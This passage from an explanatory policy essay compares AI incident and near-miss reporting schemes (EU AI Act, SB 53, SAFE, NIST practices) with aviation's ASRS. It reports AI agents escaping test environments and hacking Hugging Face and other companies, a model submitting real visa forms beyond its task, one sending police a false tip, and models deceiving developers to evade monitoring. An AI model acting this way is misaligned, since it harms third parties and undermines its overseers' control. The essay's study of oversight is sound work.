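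Kolt and colleagues also propose an incentive that does not depend on penalties. Under their principle of reciprocity, only developers that contribute information receive it. Contributors would learn about one another's risks, incidents and safeguards, while details of how each company builds its models would go only to government. This gives companies a reason to join and stops others from benefiting without contributing, but it also withholds warnings from the companies least inclined to think about safety. If airlines had followed such a rule in 1974, TWA might have had to contribute its own reports before it could learn of United's near miss at Dulles. Reciprocity makes sense for detailed technical findings, but urgent warnings should go to everyone.

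### Who could play NASA's part?

NASA knows aviation, has no power to punish pilots and already existed when the FAA needed it. Kolt and colleagues look for four qualities in a government recipient: secure handling of information, technical competence, independence, and the resources and legal authority to act on what it learns. Legal authority is awkward for a confidential scheme, because employees have reason to fear a body that can act against their companies. It is useful in the broader system Kolt and colleagues were designing, in which developers also tell governments about their training runs and safety tests. For near misses, the recipient should be able to send warnings but not impose penalties.

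The proposal's candidates for NASA's role include the AI safety institutes created by the UK and US governments, both since renamed. The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards and does not regulate AI companies, so it resembles NASA more closely than a regulator would. Either institute would need to hire people who understand the settings where AI is used. ASRS can recruit its analysts from aviation alone, but the CPS case required both a lawyer and someone who understands language models.

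The recipient would also have to keep more secrets than NASA does. A criminal could misuse an account of how a model nearly gave somebody working instructions for making a pathogen, whereas an account of a blocked radio call is harmless. Wei and Heim distinguish between safety hazards, where sharing information is critical to learning, and security weaknesses, where sharing it carries risks. An AI version of NASA's *CALLBACK* bulletin could describe the false citations in full but would have to leave out much of the pathogen case, or send it only to the affected developers.

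Suppose junior counsel had reported the false citations to such a body in February 2026. The ASRS procedure would have worked well at first, because an analyst could have called to ask which tool had produced the citations, what somebody had typed into it and why the review had missed the result. The judgment includes none of these details, and the AI Incident Database doesn't identify the product, so nobody reading either could warn the developer. De-identification would have been harder, because anyone who later read Sweeting's judgment could have matched it to a report about two invented extradition cases. The analyst would have had to describe the case more vaguely, perhaps as false citations in a government lawyer's written argument.

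The alert could then have gone to other prosecutors, barristers' chambers and the tool's developer. The CPS circulated the lessons only internally, just as United had warned only its own pilots. In its letter of 3 March, the CPS judged the risk of recurrence to be low. Seven weeks later, another CPS prosecutor decided to continue a case against a boy over an offence he allegedly committed at age 11, and cited a non-existent decision, *R v J*, three times in the written record. The judges who reviewed the decision to continue the case called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but found that the error did not affect the outcome. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, notes that the judges did not explain how the citation got there. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), the Guardian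 understands that it came from an AI response to an internet search.

This counts against circulating lessons, although it is not clear that the second prosecutor ever saw them. British lawyers had already received plenty of general warnings. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October. Another alert telling lawyers to check their citations would probably have achieved little. The detail about the internet search is more useful, because a prosecutor who would never consult a chatbot may still read the AI answer at the top of a results page. An employer could switch that feature off or have software check every citation against a legal database. A confidential interview is a good way to find such details, but someone still has to act on them.

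### When the harm is to somebody's rights

ASRS deals with threats to safety, whereas Shrishak's concerns about AI begin with discrimination and manipulation. Wei and Heim found that most reporting systems do not cover both safety and rights. Someone rejected for a job because of a biased model may want a reversal, compensation or at least an explanation. An anonymous paragraph in a safety bulletin provides none of these, and confidentiality may help the employer hide what happened.

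Aviation partly answers this by excluding accidents from ASRS's promise of confidentiality. An AI scheme could likewise exclude actual violations of rights. If an engineer finds bias in a recruitment model before anyone uses it, nobody has been wronged and a confidential report is harmless. Once the model has rejected real applicants, the case belongs with a regulator or a court. Dixon and Frase's public reporting channel would help here, and they want its designers to pay special attention to the groups that biased systems affect most.

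The line is harder to enforce than in aviation. A plane crash is obvious, but rejected applicants seldom know how a model scored them, let alone how it scored others. Only the employer may be able to see the pattern, and it would have a strong incentive to report it as a near miss. Regulators would need their own power to inspect the model's decisions, because a voluntary scheme would depend on the employer to disclose the violation.

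Confidentiality should also protect the reporter without hiding the event from the people it affects. In both CPS cases, the defence needed to know that the prosecution had relied on invented law. The boy's lawyers found the false citation only after the CPS sent them the record of its decision on 7 October 2026, 13 days before the hearing. A confidential report could have been useful alongside that disclosure, but if the report had replaced it, the lawyers would have gone into court without knowing that the cited case did not exist.

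## How do the reporting schemes created since 2023 treat near misses?

Several governments and one industry group have created or drafted reporting schemes for AI since Shrishak's article appeared, though nothing suggests that the article prompted any of them. None has all the features he asked for. The laws mostly leave out near misses, and the voluntary schemes that include them offer little protection to people who report.

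| Scheme | Near misses covered? | Voluntary? | Reporters kept confidential? | Protected from penalties? | Independent recipient? | Lessons published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrishak's proposal (2023) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Shared, without details |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | No | Authorities must protect trade secrets | No | No, a regulator | Not routinely |
| California's SB 53 | One narrow kind | No | Exempt from public-records requests | Not the company; some employees have protection from retaliation | Partly: one office receives reports, the attorney general enforces | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
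| US federal practices (October 2026) | Yes, if an AI agent nearly escapes its controls | Yes | Unclear | No guarantee | Partly: the agencies do not regulate AI developers | Companies are encouraged to publish |
| SAFE (industry draft, August 2026) | Certain kinds | Joining is; members must then report | Yes, at first | No | No, an industry body | Some, subject to security |

### The European Union dropped near misses

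The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, defined a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads, might have led or might lead" to death or other serious damage. "Might have led" describes a near miss, so the draft contained part of what Shrishak and Ryan asked for in 2022. The final Act keeps only "directly or indirectly leads". Its definition includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, which matters for Shrishak's concern about discrimination. Unlawful rejection of women by a recruitment model can be a serious incident, but the same bias is not one if engineers find it before anyone uses the model.

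Article 73 obliges providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authority that supervises the market. They have 15 days from learning of the incident, ten if somebody may have died because of it, and two if it seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The duty still depends on the causal-link test that ICCL criticised. The Commission's draft guidance from September 2025 reads "indirectly" broadly, so a provider may have to report if its model misreads a scan and a doctor harms the patient by relying on the result. If the doctor spots the mistake in time, Article 73 requires no report, even though the model failed in the same way.

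An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, so Article 73 will have little to apply to before those dates. Since August 2025, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", but those too are events that have already done harm.

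### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. This fourth kind is a near miss, because nobody has to be hurt.

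According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the law aims to produce evidence for future policy. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, public bodies check those disclosures, and members of the public can also report incidents. This approach is closer to learning than to punishment, but the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report, and companies that do report get no immunity.

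New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, and the reports go to an office in the state's financial regulator. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's SB 53 on near misses. For instance, it covered a model acting without a user's request if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53.

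Shrishak also wanted reports from "deployers", but both laws apply only to developers of frontier models, the most capable ones. A prosecutor who finds an invented citation has nothing to report under either law. Responding to New York's rules, Matias and Zhang (2026) object to this narrow scope in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. People had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026, and in June researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a self-spreading computer worm. A law aimed at a few large companies will miss most of what happens with such models.

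### What companies disclosed in July 2026

In July 2026, during a security evaluation that OpenAI ran with too few safeguards, its agents left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Justin Philip Flores, a reader commenting on Accascina's article in CircleID, says Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on 16 July and OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July. Other developers then looked for similar cases and quickly found some that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from a supposedly secure environment. Flores adds that Anthropic had not been checking its own logs for such intrusions until OpenAI disclosed its case.

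The disclosures give some support to Shrishak's argument. After one company described a failure, others found the same failure internally, and United's warning could have helped TWA in the same way in 1974. But this was an easy test of voluntary disclosure, because the victim, Hugging Face, already knew about the break-in and could have announced it. A near miss has no victim who could do that. The Anthropic case also shows a limit of confidentiality and immunity, which cannot help people report events they have not noticed.

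The mandatory schemes did not do much better. California officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. GovAI recommends making near-miss reporting mandatory, which is closer to Shrishak's 2022 op-ed than to his Bulletin article. It also recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage candour, and wants the rules to cover training, evaluation and internal use, where the July failures happened.

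In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, along with its own framework for reporting them (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). In October, Anthropic disclosed two episodes (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). In the first, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real website and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The State Department processed none of them, so this was a near miss in the ordinary sense. Anthropic itself reported it to the government.

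The second episode shows why reporting deadlines can be misleading. A model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The company might well have met a 15-day deadline that ran from discovery, but the police complained of a delay of roughly two months. Starting the deadline at discovery is fair to an individual lawyer or pilot, but it gives a company no reason to search its logs.

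### SAFE, the industry's version

The draft Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) explicitly takes ASRS as its model. The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that was then one week old and had more than 120 members, published it on 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face, which had just had its own break-in, led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are reportedly not members, which would leave the alliance without the two companies whose agents caused the July incidents.

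Members would have to report three kinds of event, as Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) sets out:

- an AI system gets into somebody else's system without authorisation, or exploits it;
- an AI system breaches confidential information;
- an AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

They would also report "certain near misses". The third kind of event may itself be a near miss, because it counts even if the target suffered no damage. A company would not be excused because its staff thought the target was a simulation. This is sensible, since such a mistaken belief is often what other companies most need to hear about.

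Under the draft, members would tell affected organisations as soon as possible, and would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, according to Cybersecurity Dive. SAFE would receive a confidential report within four business days, a preliminary factual report would be made public within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs would follow within 90 days. Members would preserve evidence, including prompts and records of what the agent did. SAFE's analysts would then look for recurring failures and recommend controls, and might publish reusable tests and detection rules.

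The comparison with ASRS is looser than SAFE's supporters suggest. ASRS's promises to reporters do not cover accidents, yet *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), the Linux Foundation's official announcement, describes ASRS as a system for analysing and responding to flight accidents. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice-president, told Axios that the software surrounding an agent could act as its flight recorder. Flight recorders are also tools for accident investigation, while ASRS relies on people's accounts of what they saw and thought. SAFE would combine the two approaches. That could work well for AI, because an agent's records may reveal far more than an engineer's memory of the event, but a company that hands over its records gives up much more than a pilot who fills in a form.

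SAFE also takes reports from organisations, whereas ASRS takes them from individuals. An engineer whose employer decided that an event was not worth reporting apparently could not report it to SAFE. Member companies get no safe harbour. Julien Soriano, another Nvidia vice-president, said there had been "very little pushback", and the alliance is relying on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing threat information. But that information usually describes an attacker, while a SAFE report would describe how the company's own product went wrong. McGregor's experience with the AI Incident Database suggests that fear of legal action will keep many companies from reporting.

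Accascina, who formerly worked for the United Nations Development Programme, accepts the analogy but thinks the draft lacks a counterpart to NASA. The draft would let governments and standards bodies take part only as "non-controlling observers", and he points out in CircleID that it mentions no international public institution. He compares this with the 1998 decision to let private organisations coordinate internet names and addresses. He argues that this arrangement did not gain legitimacy to match its power until 2016. SAFE's categories and habits could likewise become fixed during a pilot phase, before outsiders have any say.

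Accascina also criticizes the draft's terms for publication, which allow some findings to be published subject to safety considerations. He worries that commercial embarrassment will come to count as one. He wants reports to stay confidential and lessons to be public by default. He thinks any exceptions should be narrow, documented, reviewable and limited in time, and that the company whose system failed should not be the only judge of them. Developers outside SAFE will need its lessons as much as pilots outside the airlines need *CALLBACK*, particularly because anyone can download and run an open model.

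In its announcement, the Linux Foundation partly answers the first criticism by promising independent governance and saying that no single vendor or part of the industry should control the findings. That would stop Nvidia from suppressing a report about itself, but an exchange that treats companies equally could still favour them over the public. A public body with a vote on what to publish would be a better safeguard, and it would not need to see the confidential reports.

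Flores raised a more basic objection in reply to Accascina, arguing that after the summer's disclosures legislators would be reluctant to offer AI companies the limited immunity that pilots get. Flores added that controllers can see an aircraft on radar even if the pilot reports nothing, whereas an AI oversight body knows about only what companies volunteer. Accascina called this a "very good point" and answered that SAFE would at least offer a common system of record rather than none. SAFE is still a request for comments, so this modest defence is fair.

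### A common form

A company that operates in several countries may have to describe the same event in several different ways. The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, is meant to prevent this. It sets out 29 criteria for describing an AI incident, seven of them mandatory. It is a standard form that a regulator or a scheme such as SAFE could adopt, and it would help with the problem of incompatible records, which Dixon and Frase found in American healthcare. However, it does not give a worried engineer anyone to report to in confidence, and it cannot make anyone report.

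Most countries have few reporting arrangements to standardise yet. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information available up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% of them, so at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Washington's voluntary channel

In the United States, Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced a bill in 2024 for a voluntary national database of AI security and safety incidents, including near misses, but Congress did not pass it. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, designed an AI incident reporting hub modelled partly on ASRS. Reporters could describe harm that was merely plausible. The form would require as little information as possible, to save them time and reduce the fear of leaking secrets, but they could add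 as much as they liked. The hub would also analyse its reports, which the existing public list of software vulnerabilities does not do. It remains a design, and in November NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed the sharing of incident information as future work.

Federal agencies have moved faster on near misses involving AI agents that act without instruction. On 16 October 2026, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. A "control near-miss" is an event that stopped short of this but carried "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk"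 of it. The agencies ask companies to set criteria and severity scores for both, and Hoefer notes that the document creates channels for sharing them with the government.

These definitions cover events at a much earlier stage than the EU's do. The visa applications harmed nobody, but they count as a control incident because the model acted outside its task on a live government website. If a safeguard had blocked the first submission, the event could have been a control near-miss. The practices therefore cover events two steps away from harm. They are also much narrower than Shrishak's proposal, since they exclude actions that an attacker caused and do not cover problems such as a biased recruitment model or a dangerous route on a navigation app. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" also leaves plenty of room for judgement, though this matters little in a voluntary scheme.

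The government's treatment of people who report has been inconsistent. According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), Anthropic's visa disclosure prompted the first action of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force has no statutory authority, so this was a threat without legal force. But another company could easily have concluded that Anthropic's candour had caused the trouble.

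By mid-November the task force had changed its approach and advised federal agencies to limit, for 12 months, the regulatory liability of companies that voluntarily report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Officials reportedly feared that the existing standards for taking action discouraged companies from sharing information. This is the closest any of these schemes has come to the FAA's waiver, but it is far weaker. It is only advice, which agencies may apply differently, and it cannot stop a private lawsuit or a state prosecution.

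Independence is another weak point. One of the task force's four leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue AI companies for deceiving or harming consumers. The FAA had a similar problem in 1975, before NASA took over its reporting scheme. NIST's AI centre looks more like NASA, but the Associated Press reported in November that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026).

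External audits, the newest step, may help with events that companies fail to notice or prefer to keep quiet. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to bring in external safety auditors by 31 December. Auditors with access to a company's logs could count how often agents crossed their limits and compare the total with the number of reports, much as Price compared radar tracks with pilots' reports at Reagan airport. However, the companies would be paying the auditors.
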